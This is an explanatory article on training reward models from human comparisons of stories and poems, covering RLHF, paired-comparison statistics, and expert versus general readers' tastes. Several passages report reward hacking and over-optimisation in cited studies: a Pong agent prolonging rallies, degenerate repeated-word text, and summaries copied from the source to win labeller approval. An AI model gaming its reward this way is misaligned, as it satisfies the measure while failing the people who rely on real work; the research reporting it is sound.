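# Reward models trained on human comparisons of stories and poems, and the limits on the quality they can produce

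## How comparisons between two texts train a language model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of writing by how likely people are to prefer it. Engineers build one by showing readers two texts written for the same prompt, recording which text each reader picks, and adjusting the network until its scores agree with the picks as often as possible. They then use the scores to train a second network, the language model that does the writing. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. It took its modern form between 2017 and 2022. It suits fiction and poetry because readers' judgement is almost the only way to assess them.

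The network that writes is a language model, a program that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text it begins from is the prompt, for example a request for a short poem about a harbour at night. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a poem gives the probability of the whole poem, so for each prompt the language model defines a probability distribution over every text it might produce. The language model is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Improving the policy means moving probability from worse poems to better ones.

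A language model is first trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text, good and bad alike. This training doesn't correct the model for writing badly. For some tasks a program can supply that correction, by comparing a sum with the right answer or running code against tests. A program can also check that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but not whether the lines are good. The nearest automatic substitute is to measure how closely a text resembles a human example. Two good poems on the same subject may share hardly any words, and the method works badly even for summaries, where there are facts to get right. ROUGE, a standard measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that ROUGE agreed with people about which of two summaries was better about 57%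 of the time when both came from models that had only imitated human examples. When both came from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

### The three stages

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to fiction in an early, small-scale experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The model had to continue a passage of 32 to 64 tokens with roughly one more sentence in a chosen style. One version had to write positive, happy continuations, and another had to write vividly descriptive ones.

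Training starts with collecting comparisons, each of which is one reader's choice between two texts for the same prompt. The language model wrote four continuations of each passage, and a paid labeller picked the best. Each pick gave three comparisons, since the winner beat each of the others, and the labeller had to read the passage only once. For the descriptive style, the researchers told labellers to count only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells, and added about 50 examples with the researchers' own judgements. Five thousand picks were enough for the main result.

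To build the reward model, the team next took a copy of the language model, which already captures a good deal about English, and gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, or score. They then adjusted the network so that the continuation a labeller had picked tended to score higher than its rivals. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and a larger difference represents a greater chance that a reader would pick the higher-scoring text.

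In the last stage, the policy writes continuations, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make continuations with better-than-expected scores more probable. Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations in this stage, or 400 for every choice made by a person. The reward model is needed because paying people to read that many continuations would be too expensive.

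This stage penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before the stage began. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of text that the original language model writes, and its scores for very different text may be worthless. When the team trained a policy without the penalty to maximize an automatic score for positive sentiment, one of the continuations read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

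KL divergence measures that movement. Each text the policy writes has a ratio, its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over many such texts, in units called nats. Zero means that nothing has changed, and each further nat multiplies the typical ratio by about 2.7. Ziegler and colleagues held the descriptive policy at 6 nats, which means that a typical continuation had become about 400 times more probable than before training. They let the happy policy go to 10 nats, or about 22,000 times. The penalty weight, β, is the number of points deducted from the score for each nat, so at β = 0.1 a policy 10 nats away loses one point. Because the labellers judged only style, the penalty was also the main thing keeping the sentences coherent and on topic.

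The team tested both policies on 1,024 new passages, deciding each one by a majority vote of three labellers. Labellers preferred the happy policy to the untrained model on 88% of passages and the descriptive policy on 86%. In one passage, a traveller called Ailia looks back to see whether anyone is following her. The untrained model continued with "There were no signs of anyone," and the descriptive policy with "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." Raising the number of picks from 5,000 to 20,000 brought no clear gain. On 77% of passages, labellers also preferred the happy policy to one trained against a classifier of Amazon product reviews, so a few thousand human judgements of the actual task worked better than an existing classifier for a similar task.

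Cheerfulness and physical detail are easy targets, however, because almost anyone can spot them in a single sentence. The experiment did not address plot, character or surprise, and the same labelling company supplied the judges for both training and testing. The result does show that the three stages work on fiction and that a simple stylistic preference is easy to teach.

### Why readers compare texts and do not grade them

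Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to mark texts out of ten. Such marks look more informative than a choice between two texts, but they caused several problems. Some conscientious labellers marked harder than others. Where most marks were 7s and 8s, a careless labeller could escape detection by handing out 7s and 8s. Marks also drifted as the policy changed during training, because labellers adjusted to the new texts, and a 7 late in the project did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choosing between two texts avoids most of these problems because the same reader judges both at the same moment. The drawback is that a comparison does not show whether the winner is good or only the less bad of two failures.

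A single comparison does not show how much better the winner is, but many comparisons together do. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how in the 1920s. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, arranged in all 171 possible pairs, and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each. Suppose that 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55% call B worse than C. The gap in seriousness between A and B must then be much larger than the gap between B and C. Thurstone assumed that the perceived seriousness of an offence follows a bell curve around an average, which let him calculate the size of each gap from the share of votes. A 90% majority corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations of the perceived difference and a 55% majority to 0.13, so the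 first gap is about ten times the second.

The resulting scale predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had done so, though for some other pairs the error reached 8 or 9 percentage points. In the direct vote, 56% rated homicide more serious than rape, yet rape came out higher on the scale because the scale also took account of how each compared with the other seventeen offences. Thurstone thought this might be due to unreliable data, but a single scale need not reproduce every vote used to build it.

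*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published the same year, also discussed scales for handwriting and English composition. In it, Thurstone considered it safe to assume a bell curve for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A group judging poetry could plausibly be split in this way.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model of preference that reward models now use, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined this model with modern neural networks to train simulated robots and Atari game players. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. A reward model learned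 from these choices, and the robot or game player learned to score well on the reward model. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which, like poems, are hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise.

Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons worked much better than training it to predict scores, but on the Atari games neither method was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find it easier to be consistent when making them.

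### Doing better than the human examples

Imitation training does not push a policy to write better than humans, because it raises the probability of every human example, including the poor ones. Training a reward model requires only people who can tell a better text from a worse one, and they are easier to find than people who can write the better text. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts, which often include the poster's own short summary, to test whether this makes a difference in practice.

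The team trained some models only to imitate those summaries, and others by the three stages, using about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers then chose between each model's summary and the one the post's author had written. They preferred an imitation-only model's summaries 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of its size, with 1.3 billion parameters, the figure was 61% after training on comparisons. For a larger one, with 6.7 billion, it was still about 65% after the researchers corrected for the greater length of its summaries. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the top mark to 45% of this larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the post authors' summaries and 20% of those by an imitation-only model of the same size.

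So training with a reward model can make a policy write better summaries than the human examples it started from. Those examples set a low standard, since people posting on a forum don't put much effort into their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford the obvious control, which was to spend the same money on high-quality human summaries and train a model to imitate those. The experiment does not show how such a policy would compare with examples by skilled writers.

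Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general assistants by applying the same three stages to almost anything a user might ask. They hired 40 contractors as labellers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts in the reward model's data. One illustrative prompt is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Stories were thus one task among many in the training of assistants, and the same reward model scored them, summaries and rewritten paragraphs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this model had learned the preferences of their labellers and, to a degree, of the researchers who instructed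 them.

This work is old, and the models were small by the standards of 2026. The numbers are evidence about the method, but they are little evidence of how well a current model writes.

### Three separate limits

Disagreement among readers limits how accurate a reward model can be. Accuracy here means the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model picks the same text as the reader. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven labellers compared two summaries of a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress. Four chose a summary that covered more but contained a mistake, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the point of the post. A reward model that sides with the majority agrees with four of the seven labellers, or 57%, and no model can do better on that pair. Averaging this calculation over all pairs gives the accuracy ceiling. Some of the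 disagreement comes from carelessness, which extra readers can average out. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The rest comes from differences of judgement, which a larger network cannot remove.

A separate limit comes from the reward model's errors. Even if all readers agreed, the model would learn their preferences from a finite number of texts and get some things wrong, and a policy trained against it drifts towards whatever it overrates. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the rallies went on without end. In the summarisation work, light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until higher scores went with summaries people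 liked less. Researchers call this over-optimisation. More comparisons, especially of the policy's latest texts, can postpone it.

The hardest limit to detect is that readers' choices may not reflect the quality that the builders wanted. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from fiction to summaries. Labellers preferred their policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but 71% of the sentences in the policy's summaries were copied whole from the post. Copied sentences are rarely false, and a hurried labeller can check for copying quickly, so the researchers suspected that some labellers were rewarding it as a shortcut. A flawless reward model would have learned to reward copying too, and high agreement among the labellers would only have made the result look more trustworthy.

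Stiennon and colleagues brought their labellers' judgements of summaries closer to their own by training the labellers at length, answering questions in a shared chat room and regularly comparing the two groups' choices. The groups eventually agreed 77% of the time. This method works if the researchers know what a good summary is. The team warned that where people disagree about what is good, the researchers' judgement is probably the wrong standard, and someone has to decide whose judgement to use instead.

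## Choosing the readers: experts and the general public disagree

Almost anyone can recognise some qualities in a text, and Ziegler and colleagues needed no specialists to tell them whether a sentence was cheerful. It is harder to settle whether a page of fiction is well written, and people with graduate training in writing have judged the same pages the opposite way from everyone else. A reward model trained on one group's choices could therefore push a policy towards prose that the other group likes less.

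Expert readers here are people with professional or graduate training in writing, such as critics, editors and postgraduate writing students. General readers are everyone else, including people who read a lot.

### One set of pages, two groups of readers

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes (MFAs) to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, a writer received twenty sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the content. Three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. Three writers wrote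 excerpts for each author, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with an AI excerpt on the same content.

The same 28 writers then acted as expert readers, though none judged their own work. The researchers also hired 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Nobody knew which excerpt came from a machine. In one task, readers picked the better-written excerpt. In another, they also saw the passage by the real author and picked the excerpt that better captured the style. Three experts and 19 general readers judged every pair on each question and explained each choice in two or three sentences. A second round, with different AI texts, brought the total to 10,920 judgements.

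Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The ratio here is the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they choose the human one, so 1 means no preference and anything below 1 means readers prefer the human writers. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, its odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The odds for the human excerpt are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and the ratio between the two is about 5.4, so a large ratio can describe a fairly ordinary majority.

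On writing quality, experts chose the AI excerpt in about 27% of judgements (odds ratio 0.13), while general readers chose it in about 57% (odds ratio 1.82). The expert estimate is imprecise because there were only 28 experts, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval corresponds to no more than 35%. On style, experts chose the AI excerpt about 29% of the time and general readers were evenly split.

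*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reanalyses the same experiment, with the same 28 experts and 131 general readers, so it is not a replication. It counts the majority vote of three experts as one verdict on each pair, and by that count the experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases. This doesn't mean that their preference was stronger than the first paper suggested, because majority voting enlarges a lead. If three readers each have a 73% chance of choosing the human excerpt, and choose independently, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

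In the written explanations of their choices, general readers mostly discussed flow, organisation and clarity. They often called the preferred excerpt easier to follow, or mentioned its emotional effect without asking how the writer had achieved it. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and about whether a device served the passage's meaning. Both groups gave these reasons because they were asked to, so the explanations may partly reflect the vocabulary each group had available.

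The experts may also have recognised which excerpts were written by AI. Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the AI excerpts in this round. Experts avoided excerpts with high Pangram scores. When they judged writing quality, the odds of their choosing an excerpt at the top of the scale were about seven and a half times lower than for one at the bottom. General readers did not penalise these excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' choices, and three measured features of style together for about 25%, which leaves most of the link unexplained. Perhaps the experts disliked qualities that nobody measured, or perhaps they guessed that an AI had written the excerpt and marked it down for that. Anyone who collects comparisons between human and AI prose faces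 the same uncertainty, because readers can still find signs of AI writing in the text when the author's name is removed.

### How closely readers agree with one another

The two groups also differed in how far their members agreed among themselves. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' κ (kappa), a statistic that corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce. Take two readers from the same group and a pair of texts that both have judged. If Pₒ is the share of such cases in which the two readers made the same choice, and Pₑ is the share to expect if they had chosen independently at the group's overall rates, then

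κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For writing quality κ was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers.

These κ values are easier to understand as rates of agreement. Experts chose the human excerpt 73% of the time and the AI excerpt 27%, so two experts choosing independently at those rates would agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A κ of 0.41 puts their actual agreement 41% of the way from that chance level to 100%, or at about 77%. General readers split 57 to 43, which gives a chance level of 51%. With a κ of 0.08, they agreed about 55% of the time.

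General readers made 2,850 judgements of quality in this round and favoured AI prose in 57% of them, a far bigger lean than luck would produce over so many judgements, so they weren't just guessing. But one general reader's choice is very little help in predicting another's on the same pair. A reward model trained on such choices can learn the overall lean towards AI prose much more easily than which particular texts people like, and the low agreement between readers also puts a low ceiling on its accuracy.

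κ cannot separate carelessness from real differences of taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected varied tastes among the general readers. They admitted only people with a perfect record on earlier Prolific tasks, and the required explanations made it harder to click at random, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole story. A builder who wants to know could show the same pair to the same reader twice, some weeks apart. A reader with an unusual but settled taste will mostly repeat the choice, and a careless one will not.

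### What changed after training on an author's books

For the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on new material. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happened in each excerpt, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They excluded the test passages from the training material. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, and readers compared it with the three human excerpts for the same author.

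| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio, quality | Share choosing the AI text | κ, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

After fine-tuning, the experts switched to preferring the AI excerpt, choosing it by majority vote in 62% of cases by Chakrabarty and Dhillon's count. The shift was larger on style, where experts preferred the AI excerpt in 74% of individual judgements and general readers in 80%. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, and the experts' penalty for detectable prose largely disappeared.

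The experts also agreed with one another more than before, although their votes were now split much more evenly between human and AI. Two experts made the same choice on about 84% of pairs. They seem to have shared a view of which individual excerpts were good, because if they had simply been voting for or against machines, a 58 to 42 split would have come with much more disagreement. The exact value of κ deserves some caution, since this round had only 30 AI excerpts, each in three pairs, and a few obvious successes and failures would be enough to raise it.

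This improvement came from ordinary imitation training on unusually good writing, without a reward model or any readers' choices. Such training comes close to the control that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford, and for fiction it did very well, at a median cost of $81 per author. It is probably worth trying before spending heavily on comparisons, which should then be collected on texts that the fine-tuned policy writes. The experiment did not test whether a reward model could produce a similar gain from GPT-4o's ordinary prose.

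The contest was also unequal. The human writers had twenty sample passages and whatever they remembered of the author, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. Both sides wrote at most 450 words in another author's voice, from an outline they had not written. This tested their sentences and tone but gave them no chance to invent a plot or develop a character, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer a novel by a machine. The benefit also didn't extend to every author. On writing quality, the change in the AI's share of choices ranged from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 46, and was unrelated to how many words the author had published.

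### Why studies of AI fiction contradict one another

Many studies have compared human and AI stories, with conflicting results. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suspected that much of the conflict came from differences between the readers. They reanalysed five public datasets with a combined 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 people, from business students to professional critics.

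They began by reducing each story to 17 measurements. Some were simple, such as the average length of the sentences, the variety of the vocabulary and a readability index based on long words. Others used language models to estimate how cheerful the text was, how much its mood varied, how similar each sentence was to the next, and how predictable the wording was. Marco and colleagues imagined each reader as carrying a set of weights, one for each feature. The value of story x to reader j would then be

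Uⱼ(x) = Σ wⱼf · xf,

where xf is the story's measurement on feature f, wⱼf is the importance of that feature to the reader, and the sum runs over all 17 features.

A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, predicted people's preferences better than a simple weighted sum. The team trained one forest for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher, based on the differences between the stories on the 17 features. Each forest is in effect a very small reward model for a single person. An algorithm then sorted the readers into two clusters using only how heavily each reader's forest relied on each feature.

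The clusters largely matched expertise. One consisted mainly of general readers, whose forests relied on sentence length, complexity of syntax, variety of vocabulary and readability. These readers seemed to like elaborate sentences made of easy words. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other cluster, where rhythm, range of themes, variety of rhetorical devices and changes of mood counted for more. Creative-writing students were split between the two.

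One of the datasets, made up of synopses of imaginary films by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4, shows what the second cluster was responding to. On the team's scale of average mood, where higher means more cheerful, GPT-4's synopses scored 0.78 and Pron's 0.05. Pron also varied his sentence lengths much more. The six literary experts who read the synopses scored GPT-4's text above Pron's 13% of the time.

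Across the datasets, readers with more expertise favoured the AI text less often. Business students reading film synopses favoured it in 58% of cases, creative-writing students in 23%, and critics and writers comparing AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker* in 2%. These figures fit the explanation, but they don't prove it, because the texts changed along with the readers. The business students compared a small language model's synopses with short ones from sites such as Wikipedia, while the critics and writers compared stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with stories from one of the most selective magazines in the world. General readers might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. In the creative-writing students' dataset, GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers on most of the ten criteria. The overall figure of 23% was low because the dataset also included stories by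 eleven other models, many of them much weaker.

The clusters are open to a similar doubt, because a forest can only learn to use features that separate the liked stories from the disliked ones in its own dataset. Readers of the same dataset will therefore tend to look alike whatever their tastes. Marco and colleagues note that the clusters appeared despite large differences between the datasets, and that their method shows associations, not causes. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues is still better evidence that the readers themselves make the difference, because both groups judged identical pairs. *The Reader is the Metric* adds a plausible account of which features each group responds to.

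### What general readers make of stories and poems

The best-known experiment on poetry appears in Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 paper, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. Porter and Machery used ChatGPT 3.5, a model from late 2022, to write poems in the styles of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present day, and did not select the best results. Non-expert readers then tried to tell these poems from real ones by the same poets. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements, slightly below chance, because they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones. In a second experiment, general readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

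Porter and Machery explain the result by the simplicity of the AI poems. These conveyed a mood or an image plainly, while readers who could not follow a difficult human poem mistook its difficulty for a machine's incoherence. That seems likely when someone reads Chaucer or T. S. Eliot for the first time without notes. The experiment had no expert readers, so it can't show how differently they would have judged the same poems. And if readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler, the result reflects the conditions of reading as much as taste. Readers often get more from a poem on a second or third reading, and a paid participant has little reason to reread.

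*Bot or not*, a larger and more recent study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested short stories (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). In the study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories on comparable themes, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. An earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 readers, had the same pattern. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), broadcast on December 2, presented the work as new research, but it covered the same study.

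With so many readers, the averages for these six stories are quite precise. They are weaker evidence of how people rate AI fiction in general, because a different set of three human stories might have reversed the result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used fewer readers and many more stories. They gave 380 readers a collection of 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students who did not write professionally. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but felt less absorbed in the AI stories. A statistical analysis traced the difference to ChatGPT's infrequent use of personal pronouns. General readers evidently don't always prefer AI fiction, and the result depends partly on what researchers ask. A reward model trained on readers' judgments of quality would therefore differ from one trained on how absorbed they felt.

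A much larger but less controlled test points to a slight preference for AI writing. More than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in *The New York Times* that compared passages by humans and AI, and Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI text. Newspaper readers who choose to take a quiz about writing are not a random sample, but they were not taking part for money.

Sears and Weisberg also tested the effect of labels. They told readers, sometimes falsely, that a person or ChatGPT had written a story. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. Il Foglio reports an increase of 3%, about half the difference in quality ratings between the AI and human stories. The business students in Marco and colleagues' data also gave lower ratings to texts labelled as AI work. Readers who supply comparisons for a reward model should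 therefore not be told who wrote the texts; otherwise the model may learn their bias against AI writing.

### Missing the craft, or a different taste

One argument for choosing experts is that general readers overlook craft and reward prose that is easy to take in. General readers focus on clarity when they explain their choices, they tolerate clichés that experts object to, and they agree so little about individual texts that they hardly seem to share a standard. Experts have read more and have practised noticing how a passage works. On this view, developers who want excellent writing should ask the people who can recognise it.

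The opposing view is that expert taste is one taste among several, and that its consistency comes largely from a shared education. The 28 experts in the experiment were between 25 and 35 years old, lived in the United States and were nearly all MFA candidates in fiction, with one poet among them. They were also judging the work of their peers. What such programmes teach changes over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's account of how "show, don't tell", the slogan of the 1940s and 1950s, gave way to "find your voice". A similar panel seventy years ago might have agreed just as firmly on different favourites. Marco and colleagues also think the idea of a universal standard for good writing is probably an oversimplification. Thurstone's caveat about split groups of judges fits this case rather well.

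The fine-tuning results give some support to the first view. Fine-tuning removed most of the mannerisms of AI prose, and the AI's share of votes rose from 57% to 70% among general readers and from 27% to 58% among experts. If general readers had liked those mannerisms, the AI's share among them should have fallen. They seem to have tolerated faults that experts found hard to forgive, while also preferring prose without them.

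This argument has gaps. The second round covered 30 of the 50 authors, and fine-tuning changed more than the clichés, including how closely the excerpts resembled a famous writer's work. Even if the argument holds, it applies only to changes that both groups welcome. When experts value a withheld explanation or an unresolved ending that general readers find annoying, no experiment on preferences can show who is right. Researchers could teach a group of general readers for a term and repeat the comparisons to see whether their choices moved towards the experts', but a sceptic would reply that the readers had simply acquired their teachers' taste.

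### What each group costs and what the reward model inherits

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality, or $7.50 each. General readers earned about $15 an hour. Each comparison involves reading up to 900 words and writing an explanation, so a reasonable guess is ten an hour, or $1.50 each. At those rates, 5,000 comparisons would cost $37,500 from experts and $7,500 from general readers.

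The cheaper comparisons contain less information, though. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average over n readers as nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ), if κ is taken as the reliability of one reader. With a κ of 0.08, it takes eight general readers to match the reliability of one expert with a κ of 0.41. Eight general readers cost $12, while the expert costs $7.50. With the second round's figures, it takes about fifteen general readers. The calculation is rough, and a reward model can learn from readers spread over many different pairs instead of eight on each, but the low price per comparison is misleading. Adding general readers also brings the average closer to what general readers like, not what experts like.

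Experts are harder to find in large numbers. If 28 of them supplied 5,000 comparisons, each would make about 180, and one person's dislike of similes could noticeably affect the reward model. A panel drawn entirely from American fiction programmes would also pass on the tastes of that background, even to a model meant for children's stories or light verse, where the panel's judgement has no special authority. General readers are the more obvious choice for a product that has to please a paying public, and Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the college-educated group as broadly representative of people who buy books.

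The choice of readers also affects what the policy learns from the start. General readers already prefer the prose of a policy that writes as GPT-4o did in 2024 to that of MFA writers, so their comparisons of its prose with human prose would mostly reward it for writing as it does. Experts' comparisons would push it strongly away from clichés and unbroken cheerfulness. It is less certain how the two groups differ when both texts come from the same policy, as they usually do in training, because the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues always compared a human text with a machine's.

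A builder who mixes the two groups still has to decide how much weight to give each. In the first round, experts supplied 450 judgements of quality and general readers 2,850. Pooled without weights, these judgements favour the AI excerpt by about 53% to 47%, and the experts' strong objection to it almost disappears. Combining readers into one score raises other difficulties too, but a builder can postpone the decision with almost no extra work by storing an anonymous reader number and the reader's background with every comparison. If the dataset records only which text won, nobody can later find out whose taste the reward model has learned.

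## Building the pairs and fitting the reward model

Instead of paying readers to compare stories, a builder can make pairs at almost no cost from the votes people cast on online stories for their own enjoyment. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) did this in *LitBench* with r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea for a story and others reply with stories based on it. Readers upvote the ones they like, and the forum has accumulated more than a million stories. From these the team made 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them. Raw vote totals are a poor guide to what people prefer, so the team corrected for several distortions. It also measured how reward models performed without some of the corrections.

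### From votes to comparisons

Fein and colleagues first dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, because luck has too much influence on small totals, and stories shorter than 50 words or longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Then they paired stories written for the same prompt and kept a pair only if the gap in votes was at least 25% of the winner's total. A story with 10 votes could therefore lose only to one with 14 or more.

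A story posted soon after the prompt has more readers than one posted the next day, so it collects more votes even if people like it no better. The team therefore kept a pair only when the story with more votes was posted later. That story gathered more votes in less time, so readers probably do prefer it. The idea came from Stanford's 2023 dataset of 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments, on subjects from cooking to law.

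Suppose a prompt receives four stories. Story A appears at 9 a.m. and ends with 200 votes, B at 11 a.m. with 40, C at 2 p.m. with 60 and D at 4 p.m. with 44. They make six possible pairs. A has the most votes but appeared first, so all three of its pairs are dropped and the most popular story is missing from the data. The pair of C and D is dropped because C has more votes but appeared earlier. D appeared later than B and has more votes, but its lead of 4 is only 9% of its total, so that pair is dropped too. The only pair left is C over B, where the later story leads by 20 votes, or 33% of its total.

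The last correction was for length. In the pairs that remained, the winner was the longer story 65.25% of the time, so a reward model could have reached 65% accuracy by counting words. The team sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the winners were shorter as often, and by as much, as they were longer. Counting words would then pick the winner only half the time. However, some long stories presumably win because they have more room for character and plot, and balancing removes this preference along with any preference for length itself. A builder who thinks readers want longer stories might balance the pairs only partly.

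The finished stories average about 550 words. The training stories all date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later, so no story appears in both sets.

Some distortions remain in the votes. Reddit displays the current total next to each comment, and a high total attracts more votes, as Stanford warns in the notes on its dataset. A story can also gain votes because of its author's reputation or the hour it was posted.

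### What the filtering achieved

To check the filters, the team trained reward models with one billion parameters on two less strictly filtered datasets and tested them on the balanced test pairs. One dataset had 395,000 pairs that met the rules on minimum votes and vote gap, with no rule on posting time, and accuracy levelled off at about 65%. The other had 1.03 million pairs that met the rules on posting time and vote gap, with no minimum number of votes and no balancing of length. Accuracy levelled off at about 70%, and the reward model scored the longer story higher in most cases.

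A model of the same size trained on the 43,827 curated pairs scored above both of these, though the larger rough dataset had 23 times as many pairs. The best result from the curated pairs, 78%, came from a model with eight billion parameters, so the filters do not account for the whole rise from 70%. The comparison also favours the curated pairs, because the team prepared the test pairs with the same filters. The two rough datasets differ in more than one rule, so it is impossible to say how much the rule on posting time contributed by itself.

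Stanford researchers got a similar result with far fewer filters. They trained a model on pairs from a cooking forum, using only those in which the winner had at least twice the loser's votes, and at most five pairs per post. This model was more accurate on test pairs with a vote ratio below 3.5 and not noticeably less accurate on the rest. A builder with a large, messy source of votes should probably focus on discarding pairs before trying to collect more.

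The filters cannot change whose taste the votes reflect. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, Satan defeats God and smears his blood over the walls of an asylum.

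The published version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical analysis in which a simple model with 32 features picked the winner 61.2% of the time. Introspective protagonists, stories that comment on their own telling, and witty or darkly comic dialogue counted in a story's favour. Long passages of world-building counted against it, and first-person narration that never leaves the narrator's perspective counted against it most heavily. These are recognisable literary qualities, but they are the ones rewarded on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A builder who trains on their votes is choosing whose taste the reward model learns, even without recruiting any readers.

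### Making pairs without votes

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 story pairs, mostly without recording anyone's preference. Some 6,000 pairs came from the Chinese website Douban, and the story with more readers counted as the winner. For about 30,000 more, a language model rewrote a human story to damage one aspect of it, for example by changing the ending, and the original counted as the winner. For about 10,000, two language models continued the opening of a human story. One was also given the author's own continuation, and its version counted as the winner. For the rest, more than half the total, a language model chose between two machine-written stories.

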